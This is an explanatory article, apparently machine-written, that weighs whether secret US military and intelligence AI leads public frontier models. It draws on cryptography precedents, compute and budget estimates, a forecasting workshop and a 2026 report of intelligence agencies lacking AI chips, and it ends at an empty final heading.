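# Whether military and intelligence AI is years ahead of publicly available systems

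## What it would mean for secret AI to be ahead

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to translate intercepted messages, search satellite images, look for weaknesses in computer networks and draft reports. They keep much of this work secret, so outsiders cannot test their AI against public systems. Many people nonetheless assume that the secret systems are years ahead, usually in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, translate, answer questions in law or biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of the public record on secret AI comes from the United States.

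### Two views of who leads

*The Pentagon's Brain* (2015), by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, is a history of the US military's research agency DARPA that draws on 71 interviews with insiders and on declassified memos. In it, Jacobsen described the agency's work as "10 to 20 years ahead of the technology in the public domain", according to Shuye (2016), in *An Uncensored Look into the Pentagon’s Brain*. But the claim covers DARPA's work as a whole, not AI in particular. One of Jacobsen's examples is the drone, which began development in the 1960s and reached the battlefield in 2001.

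Other people apply the same idea to AI. *AI and the National Security State* says the US defence establishment's technology is "light years (usually by decades) ahead" of anything on sale. Its pseudonymous writer claims to have worked for that establishment in the late 1980s, but one unidentified person's memory of the 1980s is poor evidence about AI now. The reasoning is common, though, and history gives it some support. Finkbeiner, reviewing Jacobsen's book, credits DARPA with the foundations of the internet, early reconnaissance and positioning satellites, and stealth technology. In the 1970s, British government mathematicians secretly worked out a kind of cryptography that academics had yet to discover.

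OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A government with a ten-year lead would have had an equivalent system in late 2012, and today it would have one that the public won't use until 2036. People also use "ahead" to describe a lead of three months, which is a far more modest claim.

The opposing view is that agencies mostly adapt what companies build. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, argues this in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025. He calls AI probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come "almost exclusively" from the private sector. Companies may have done the work on nuclear weapons and space, but the government paid for it. Buchanan worked on AI policy inside the government but says he never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

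The technical lead of CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, says in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that the team trains no language models and simply hosts free ones from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral. This account is first-hand, but it covers only one small team and doesn't show what better-funded and more secretive offices do.

### The agencies and the companies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications (signals intelligence) and defends US government networks. It is part of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, according to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*. If any agency had built advanced AI by itself, NSA would be a likely candidate. According to its *Research Overview*, it has the largest in-house research organisation in US intelligence, with mathematicians, computer scientists and a machine learning programme. *NSA plans major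 reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency would reorganise around five mission centres, including one for AI.

The CIA's director announced a reorganisation in mid-2026, partly to make it easier for the agency to buy commercial technology, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) traces its origin to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Its programme managers choose hard problems and pay teams in universities and companies to work on them. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, its awards for fundamental research carry no restrictions on publication, although the agency does withhold such things as the performance of military systems. Jacobsen's claim that the agency does all its work in secret therefore goes too far.

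The intelligence agencies have had a smaller counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), since 2007. According to IARPA's *About Us*, it funds risky research, with AI among its main subjects, and hands the results to the agencies without deploying anything itself.

The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's equivalent of the NSA. GCHQ's *our Intelligence and Security mission in the Internet age* (2009) lists the agency's two missions as signals intelligence and the protection of government data. Britain and the United States share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance.

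The American frontier AI companies that come up repeatedly in this debate are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three sell to both the public and governments.

### What classification hides

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and they limit it to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. The United States has long used three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, based on how much damage officials expect disclosure to cause. Staff handle this material on classified networks, which are government computer networks with no connection to the internet. Microsoft spent 18 months preparing a generative AI model for one of these networks. In a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024), a Microsoft executive said the model was on a network "only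 accessible by the US government".

Secrecy covers budgets and plans as well as the AI systems themselves. The House bill to authorise US intelligence spending for 2027 would set the total in a classified schedule, according to PolicyRisk's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The Department of War (2026) published seven leading projects in its January AI strategy but kept further "special initiatives" in a classified annex, so the published strategy covers only part of the department's AI work.

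The absence of public evidence for a secret lead is weak evidence that no lead exists. For example, the CIA's technology chief would not say whether generative AI was in major use on classified networks, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). An official would have declined to answer regardless of whether the agency had an advanced system to protect.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much public silence should lower belief in a secret lead. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone who gives a secret lead a 10% chance puts the odds at 1 to 9. If there is no lead, silence is certain. If there is one and secrecy holds nine times in ten, silence has a probability of 0.9, so the odds fall to 0.9 to 9 and the belief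 slips from 10% to about 9%. If the lead would instead require something conspicuous, which outsiders would notice four times in five, silence has a probability of only 0.2 and the belief drops to about 2%. These figures are invented, but with any figures, the harder a secret would be to keep, the more silence lowers the probability that it exists.

A "top secret" stamp also doesn't show that the material is remarkable, because officials classify routine material too. The classification system works badly by the Pentagon's own account. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that attributes "dysfunction" in the department to outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying material.

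### The ladder of availability

Two stages separate a chatbot that anyone can open from a system inside a secret programme. Much confusion comes from treating everything the public cannot use as a government secret.

| Rung | Who can use the model | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available | Any person or business, free or paid | They can test it themselves |
| Restricted release | Organisations that the developer chooses | That it exists, and whatever the developer and its chosen users report |
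| Undisclosed | Staff of the company that built it, and sometimes invited testers | Usually nothing until the company announces it |
| Classified | Cleared staff in a secret programme or on a classified network | What the government releases, or what leaks |

Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Models tend to become more widely available, often quickly. CyberScoop, covering a Five Eyes warning about AI and hacking, observed that a restricted frontier model often soon has a free, open-source equal.

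The rungs describe who has access to a model, not how capable it is. A classified network may hold a model that the public has had for a year, and the most capable model in the world may be an undisclosed one that no government official has seen.

### What makes one model better than another

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training sets their values. In the main stage, a program feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model has broad abilities, which its developers extend with further training on particular tasks.

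All this comes down to multiplication on a vast scale. AI chips are processors that carry out great numbers of multiplications at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, and an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one of them. The amount of computation in a training run, or "compute", is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in real use × time

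An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

More compute has reliably produced better models. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest early signal was a 2020 paper on "scaling laws," which gave mathematical support to the hunch that computing power drives performance. Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic wrote the paper.

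Methods matter as well. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of ability, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A government could overtake AI companies by having more chips or better methods. A laboratory whose method needs a quarter of the usual computation can do with 10,000 chips what its rivals do with 40,000. A better method would also be much easier to hide than extra chips, which need buildings, electricity and suppliers, because it can be known only to a few dozen mathematicians.

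### Three kinds of lead

"Ahead" can mean a better general-purpose model, a better specialised system, or earlier access to a company's model. An agency might have any one of these without the others.

A better general-purpose model would beat every publicly available system at tasks ranging from programming to scientific reasoning. To build one, an agency would have to train its own frontier model or train a company's model much further. One contributor to an online discussion, *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, called the chance that any government has independently come close "very small", because it could neither hide the necessary computing power nor easily hire the people. The contributor offers no data. The argument is strong if a frontier model needs as much computation in secret as it does in public, but much weaker if a secret laboratory has found a far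 more efficient method.

A better specialised system does one job, or a few, better than anything the public can use. Its advantage may come from the documents it can search rather than from the underlying model. Fortune (2026) describes systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a commercial language model looks up documents in a separate library before it answers. In its example, an analyst asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf, and the assistant finds the answer in classified reports on naval deployments. ChatGPT cannot match that answer because it has no access to the reports, but that access would give the assistant no advantage on a mathematics problem. Training can also specialise the model itself. The CamoGPT team hopes for an Army model that can interpret the service's acronyms and doctrine, and the Department of War counts two decades of operational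 data among its advantages.

Officials with early access use a company's model before the public can. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models. Early access gives officials a real lead, but the company had the model first, and the lead ends on the day of public release. Officials may also receive a version with fewer safeguards. Because it refuses fewer requests, it can be more useful for an operation such as breaking into a network, even if it is no more intelligent than the public version.

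### Leads and lags as differences between dates

A capability lead is how much earlier a secret system gains an ability than any publicly available system does. Suppose a secret system first transcribes noisy radio traffic as accurately as a trained linguist in March 2030, and the first public system does so in September 2031. The capability lead is 18 months. It applies only to that ability, and it would be negative if the public system had come first.

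Deployment lag, the time between a model's public release and its availability on a classified network, puts users of that network behind the public. Buchanan regards how soon new models from Google or Anthropic reach classified spaces as one of the main tests for the US government. He compares the danger of delay to the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany learned to use. The Department of War has set itself a target of 30 days because, it says, it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

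An agency can be ahead of the public in one kind of AI and behind in another. Analysts who have a better radio transcriber than any available to the public may write up its results with a chatbot that the public has had for six months. An agency can even be both ahead and behind with a single model. For example, a company might let a dozen NSA testers try a new model in March, sell it to the public in May and deliver it to a classified network in November. The testers would have it two months before the public, and their colleagues on the network would get it six months after the public did.

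## Past cases in which secret research led or followed

Secret research has been ahead of open research several times, and some of those leads can be dated to the month. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, the mathematics of codes, which few people outside government studied before the 1970s. Another case, at a defence institute in Princeton, involved machine learning.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

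People once had to share a secret key before exchanging coded messages, and armed forces struggled to manage the vast number of keys they needed. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. Online banking and shopping now depend on this method.

James Ellis of GCHQ proved in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His paper *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* traces the idea to a wartime Bell Telephone report on secure phone calls. In the report's scheme, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, then subtract the noise. Ellis worked out the proof in a few minutes "in bed one night", but it relied on impossibly large tables of numbers, so GCHQ still had no usable method.

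Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973, within six weeks of joining the agency. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks remembers hearing about the problem from a mentor one afternoon and largely solving it at home that evening. Cocks (1973), in *A NOTE ON 'NON-SECRET ENCRYPTION'*, gave these steps:

1. The recipient picks two suitable prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N.
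2. The sender writes the message as a number smaller than N, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder.
3. The recipient finds a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1, and a number Q′ such that Q × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. These two numbers unlock the message.

If P is 5 and Q is 7, their product N is 35. The message 2 becomes 18, because 2^35 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 35. The recipient calculates the exponents P′ = 5 and Q′ = 3. Dividing 18^5 by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 18^3 by 5 also leaves 2. The only number below 35 that fits both results is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 18 has to factor 35 first. Factoring 35 is easy, but Cocks estimated that factoring N takes roughly N^(1/4) steps, or about 10^50 for a 200-digit N.

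Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT independently published a slightly more general version in April 1977, now known as RSA.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different approach. *NON-SECRET ENCRYPTION USING A FINITE FIELD* (Williamson, 1974) described an early version, and a simpler one followed. In the simpler version, two people agree on a number x, and each picks a secret number, a or b. They send each other x^a and x^b (again as remainders after division by a large number). Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number. Both get x^ab, which they can use as a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this scheme in November 1976. Williamson had written it up only three months earlier, although Ellis says the idea was much older.

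GCHQ used none of this at the time. Its staff concluded that the method was too demanding for the computers of the day, and Cocks told Chalkdust that they were right. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because there was no proof that the method was secure. The journalist Duncan Campbell pointed out in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999) that an academic with the same doubts could have asked experts anywhere in the world. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The agency was years ahead in knowledge but not in capability, because it never built a working system.

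GCHQ disclosed the work in 1997. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained to Campbell that the agency had released only web versions of the papers, so historians could not check the dates. Diffie accepted the claim anyway, and GCHQ has since published two of Ellis's papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. The evidence for an American discovery is much weaker. An NSA director claimed his agency had found public-key methods in the early 1970s, but nobody has verified this, and Campbell suspects he had heard about the British work.

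### The Data Encryption Standard

A longer lead involved a private company, IBM. In the early 1970s a bank asked it for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. This work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed with technical advice from the NSA. The US government adopted DES in 1977. It published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

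Don Coppersmith, who worked on the design of DES, explained the silence about it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and had built DES to resist it.

The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes its key into a message with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For two messages a and b and a key k,

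(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker can study how the difference between the messages changes without knowing the key. DES then passes the data through substitution tables, and some differences come out of these tables more often than others. In one table, a certain input difference gives the same output difference for 8 of 32 possible pairs, while an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give 2. When a pair of encrypted messages shows the expected difference, the attacker can deduce parts of the key.

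IBM's designers let no pattern hold for more than 8 of the 32 pairs in any table, and they arranged the tables so that an attack would need a pattern to hold through many of them in a row. An attacker would therefore need about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's machine, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

After discussing disclosure with the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage in cryptography. Academics came close to the idea in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, so the lead was about 16 years. Schneier's *Saluting the data encryption legacy* puts the NSA's lead at "two decades", which is slightly too high.

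### Hidden Markov models

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit, does research for the US government, some of it secret. The mathematician Jack Ferguson, who joined its Princeton division in 1962, describes an early advance in machine learning made there in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch and the history* (2023).

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between states nobody can see. In speech, the hidden state might be the sound a speaker is making, while the visible data are a microphone's measurements. One set of probabilities governs the moves between states, and another governs what each state produces. In 1963, Ferguson's colleague Lloyd Welch devised a way to learn both sets from the data alone. The program starts with random guesses and uses them to estimate how often the process made each move. It then updates the probability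 of moving from state i to state j:

new probability = estimated moves from i to j ÷ estimated moves out of i

The program updates the other probabilities similarly and repeats the cycle. Leonard Baum, another colleague, spent years trying to prove that each cycle makes the model fit the data better, and John Eagon eventually found a proof. Frontier models also learn by repeated adjustment, but use a different method.

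IDA had a fairly short lead in machine learning. A Soviet engineer, Stratonovich, had already described how to infer the hidden states when the probabilities are known. Welch, who had not seen that work, invented a way to learn the probabilities. Baum's group published papers in 1966, 1967 and 1970, according to the speech researcher Lawrence Rabiner in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*. The 1967 paper, which contained the proof, came about four years after Welch's invention. Jim Baker of Carnegie Mellon University read the group's papers and applied the method to speech recognition in the 1970s.

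Practical knowledge spread more slowly. In 1980 IDA obtained special permission to teach the method to selected outsiders, and Rabiner credits those lectures with making it popular. Government censors had to approve each publication, and Ferguson says much of the work on extending the method was not necessarily published. IDA's lead in using these models may therefore have been longer than four years.

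### Satellites and stealth aircraft

Secret hardware can stay ahead for longer, because outsiders who understand how it works still have to pay to build it. American spy satellites could pick out objects about a metre across by the mid-1960s. The first commercial satellite with similar resolution, Ikonos, went into orbit in 1999, more than 30 years later. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the US Air Force admitted its existence in 1988. Its lead can't be measured in years because it has no civilian equivalent, as airliners don't need to avoid radar. Although the project was secret, its designers used equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962.

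| Advance | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead | Early secret use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | None |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | None |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years | Strengthened DES |
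| Learning method for hidden Markov models | 1963 | 1967 | About 4 years | Applied to IDA's own problems |

### When agencies followed the open world

Government engineers sometimes learned from public sources what other officials already knew in secret. A leading American designer of equipment for checking arms control treaties told Campbell that he first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American*. By 1986, American monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan contained the RSA algorithm, whose essentials GCHQ had known since 1973. Cocks also learned of the public version of RSA from *Scientific American*.

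By the 1990s, NSA cryptographers were studying academic work. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier recounts a conversation with a former NSA employee who, like many colleagues, had kept Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* by his desk. They could consult the book, which collected the academic research of the time, but could not cite it. This is one person's recollection, but other evidence also suggests that the agency's lead was shrinking.

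DES helped close the gap by giving outsiders a serious cipher to study. Susan Landau, a mathematician and computer scientist, wrote in 2000 that it had helped create a community of public cryptographers. In 1999 academics found a weakness in SHA, an NSA algorithm for verifying data, that the agency said it had discovered only four years earlier. Schneier then pointed to a published attack on SHA's successor, SHA-1, that the NSA probably had not known about, and guessed that academics were "just a couple of years behind".

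Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a similar estimate in 2010. He told a conference that the agency had been far ahead in the 1980s but by then led by only "a handful of years", according to Hugh Pickens's *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*. Snow was speaking for himself, according to ADTmag (2010). He also called cryptography a mature field, although AI models found new weaknesses in it in 2026. Schneier was guessing from outside and Snow had retired, so their agreement that the lead was shrinking is more convincing than either estimate of its size.

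Deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, also reached the armed forces from outside. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train a network that recognised images far better than its rivals, and they published the method. Five years later, the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply such networks to drone video, and it turned to Google for help. No evidence has emerged that an agency developed the method before the Toronto researchers, though one could easily have afforded the graphics cards.

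### Conditions that favoured secrecy

The early mathematical leads required only a few people and very little equipment, and Cocks found his result in one evening. Cryptography also had almost no commercial market, so few outsiders were looking for the same answers. DES fits this pattern less well because IBM had a paying customer, but open research on ciphers had barely begun.

These conditions do not hold for building a frontier model, which takes vast numbers of chips and a large staff, and several rich companies are racing to sell the result. The conditions hold somewhat better for a new training method, which can begin with one person, as Welch's did. But a small secret team would compete with thousands of well-paid researchers looking for similar improvements, and it would need a lot of computing power to test the method on a large model.

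DES may be a closer precedent for frontier AI than GCHQ's work. IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, and the company kept it secret after talking to the NSA. AI companies employ many of the people most likely to make the next discovery, so a secret lead could begin inside one of them.

### A forecast based on past inventions

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports the results of a three-hour online workshop in 2025, where six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met to estimate whether the American government would lead a future AI project. The experts included people who had worked at the Defense Department, the CIA and IARPA.

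The question concerned "AIR-10", an AI system that would make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build the first one by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that the government would acquire the finished model and also decide when to start and stop its development.

The organisers used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants made private estimates and gave their reasons, then read each other's answers under pseudonyms. They also studied 35 past American innovations, sorted into five reference classes. After a discussion, they made final estimates, which the organisers averaged without asking anyone to agree.

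| Reference class | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects, costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Advanced AI could belong to all five classes, so the estimate depends heavily on which class seems the best comparison. A simple statistical model that weighted them equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The participants' median estimates were lower, averaging 34%, and their 90% intervals averaged 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The historical data led eight of the eleven participants to raise their estimates, but most participants' final estimates were close to their initial ones.

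Of the 34%, participants gave 14% to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% to a single contractor, 4% to nationalising a company midway through the work, and 3% to legally compelling a company to do it. The remaining 4% went to a single government laboratory, the closest match to the idea of an agency building its own superior AI. Four participants argued that such laboratories were far behind industry in computing power and especially in talent. This is informed opinion, but anyone who knew of a classified programme could not have mentioned it.

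The 34% forecast is for a future project, so it is not the chance that a superior secret system exists today. It covers projects the government announces openly as well as secret ones. A project would not count as government-led if officials only acquired a model that a company had already finished. Participants gave a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if one succeeded.

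### Which leads enter the record

Ellis explained that cryptographers usually reveal secrets only when "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Outsiders had already caught up when GCHQ disclosed its work, two decades after academics had published the same ideas, and when Coppersmith wrote about DES, four years after Murphy's paper. A discovery that no outsider has repeated would probably still be secret, so the known cases may leave out the longest leads. In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, Schneier considers it reasonable to assume that the NSA knows techniques that academics do not for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer kind of public-key system.

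The best-remembered cases make secret research look more successful than it was. People retell the story of how Clifford Cocks devised a public-key encryption scheme at GCHQ in one evening, but few write about secret projects that failed or government cryptographers who learned from a textbook. His colleague James Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ had not anticipated one major class of public-key schemes, those based on the knapsack problem. Without a list of every secret project, nobody can work out how often secrecy produces a lead.

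The workshop's data on past AI developments has a similar gap because it included only models with more than 1,000 academic citations. A secret model cannot get citations, so the 23% figure would be the same however many secret models the government had built.

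## Money, chips and researchers compared

Outsiders can estimate much of the money, chips and staff that companies have for building frontier models. For governments, they can see the largest budget totals, some individual budget requests and an occasional leak.

### Budgets

The US government could afford to build a frontier model. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.15 trillion in ordinary funding and $350 billion more in a separate bill, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). The intelligence agencies asked for $81.9 billion under the National Intelligence Program, their main joint budget, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That money also has to pay for satellites, listening stations and salaries,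 and outsiders can't tell how much would go to AI because the committee put the details in a classified annex.

Some large requests involve AI but not frontier models. The administration wants $54.6 billion in 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which deals with drones and other weapons that can operate with little human control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026). By August 2026, the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA had already spent billions on AI projects such as autonomous weapons and tests of military networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The reporters still found the agencies struggling to keep up with the companies' models.

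Money for everyday AI software is tighter than these totals suggest. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most military commands buy this software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran has drained those accounts. Lackey's company sells planning software to the military, so he has an interest in the argument. A secret programme would also probably have its own funding. The Energy Department has a similar problem with the Genesis Mission, its publicly announced programme to use AI in science. A year after the launch, the programme's director was still asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

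The companies spend far more on AI computing. Amazon alone told investors in February 2026 to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, although not all of it was for AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) projected that spending on AI hardware in the United States would average $230 billion a year through 2027.

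Single projects have reached the same scale. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating to guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease one data-centre campus in Ohio. A separate deal worth up to $350 billion would cover the chips. The federal government owns the site but was planning for a company to run the chips there, and the commerce secretary was helping to choose which AI company would get the power.

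### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These "hyperscalers" run the largest cloud services and data centres.

Epoch AI bases its estimates on chip makers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' figures. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second with the number an H100 can perform. Eight-bit arithmetic is fast but imprecise, and is common in AI. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

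The estimates count chips by owner, not by user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity, so the chips they rent count as Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's. Chips that Amazon operates for the CIA would presumably count as Amazon's too. The other 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese companies and others, including some that Epoch AI cannot identify.

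The government's supercomputers are small by comparison. El Capitan, which the Energy Department uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus cluster in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Berg and Ho note that xAI built it in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very fast.

The Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory is exploring a centre with 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia makes for AI. It expects private investors to provide most of the money (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Newer chips would make the centre faster than the original Colossus, but in 2026 the laboratory was still only asking companies for ideas.

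### What a training run costs

AI companies rarely publish the cost of training a model, but the amount of computation used gives a rough estimate. Berg and Ho estimate that training xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run known in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10^26 operations. Completing that training in 100 days would take about 116,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed.

At Berg and Ho's price for computing power, 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, an H100 costs about $45,000 and the hardware for Grok 3 would cost about $5.3 billion. If the chips last four years, using them for 100 days would cost about $360 million, plus electricity, salaries and failed experiments.

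Newer models probably cost much more. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Two years of that growth from Grok 3, released in February 2025, would bring the largest run to 6.4 × 10^27 operations in early 2027. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Even if chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, as Berg and Ho assume, the hardware would cost about $55 billion and the run about $3.8 billion. These figures are extrapolations, and the true ones for any one model could be several times higher or lower.

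A government could find $3.8 billion for a training run much more easily than $55 billion for the hardware. A company can rent the chips for a few months or use them afterwards to serve paying customers. A secret laboratory that needed its own isolated data centre would have to pay for the whole centre, with no customers to share the cost.

### The chip shortage of May 2026

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that American spy agencies did not have the chips to run some of the latest public models (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). The Times said the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy more, but Congress still had to agree. The administration was also moving $800 million from elsewhere in the budget to get some computing capacity sooner.

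Part of the $9 billion was for data centres that could house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which needs liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The newest versions of ChatGPT required this chip, but the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use them on classified networks because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable buildings. The agencies ran most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud, and the year before, Amazon had announced a $50 billion programme to upgrade its services for the government.

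Money would not have solved the problem quickly. Classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security rules, so a cloud company can't just hand over part of a commercial one. Agency staff could work on unclassified networks instead, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a new agreement as well as new chips.

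Anthropic's Mythos could also run on the previous generation of chips, which offered a way around the shortage. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA keep using the model even though the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had declared Anthropic a supply chain threat.

The reporters relied on unnamed current and former officials, some of whom may have wanted to help the funding request succeed. The White House would not discuss the shortfall and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims". But it did not deny the request in that statement, and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief data scientist, said on the record that the intelligence agencies needed the best chips, models and talent.

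The chip shortage is much better evidence than official silence, because a shortage would be surprising if the agencies had a large secret lead. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one for a few thousand analysts. An agency that had trained a better model than ChatGPT would already own enough modern chips to run ChatGPT, and would have less need of it. A separate programme might have its own chips, unknown to the officials who spoke to the reporters, but it would have had to acquire many more than the rest of the intelligence agencies were struggling to get.

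### What Congress did about the request

On June 24 the administration asked Congress for $67.1 billion in extra defence money for 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists $12.1 billion of it under "Other Classified Programs" and $5.1 billion under "Cybersecurity and Autonomy". The $9 billion would fit within the classified item, but no public document shows that it is included. Lackey complained that the request contained no dedicated money for AI software.

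The intelligence committees handled the 2027 budget separately. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill in May, with the amounts classified. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill "significantly increasing funding" for access to frontier models, without giving an amount. These bills authorise spending, but the agencies can't spend the money until Congress also appropriates it.

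Congress had not passed the regular 2027 appropriations by September, and instead passed a stopgap law that held agencies at 2026 funding levels until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). In late November it was discussing another. A stopgap normally leaves out new programmes, so the White House sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted, which covered 22 Pentagon programmes, with more to follow. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) mentions missile defence, submarines and a new battleship among the exceptions, but no AI chips.

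The public record therefore doesn't show whether the agencies got the $9 billion, which Congress could have approved in a classified account. Meanwhile, companies have offered the agencies more of their own computing capacity. In June Amazon announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centres approved for classified work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

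### What $9 billion would buy

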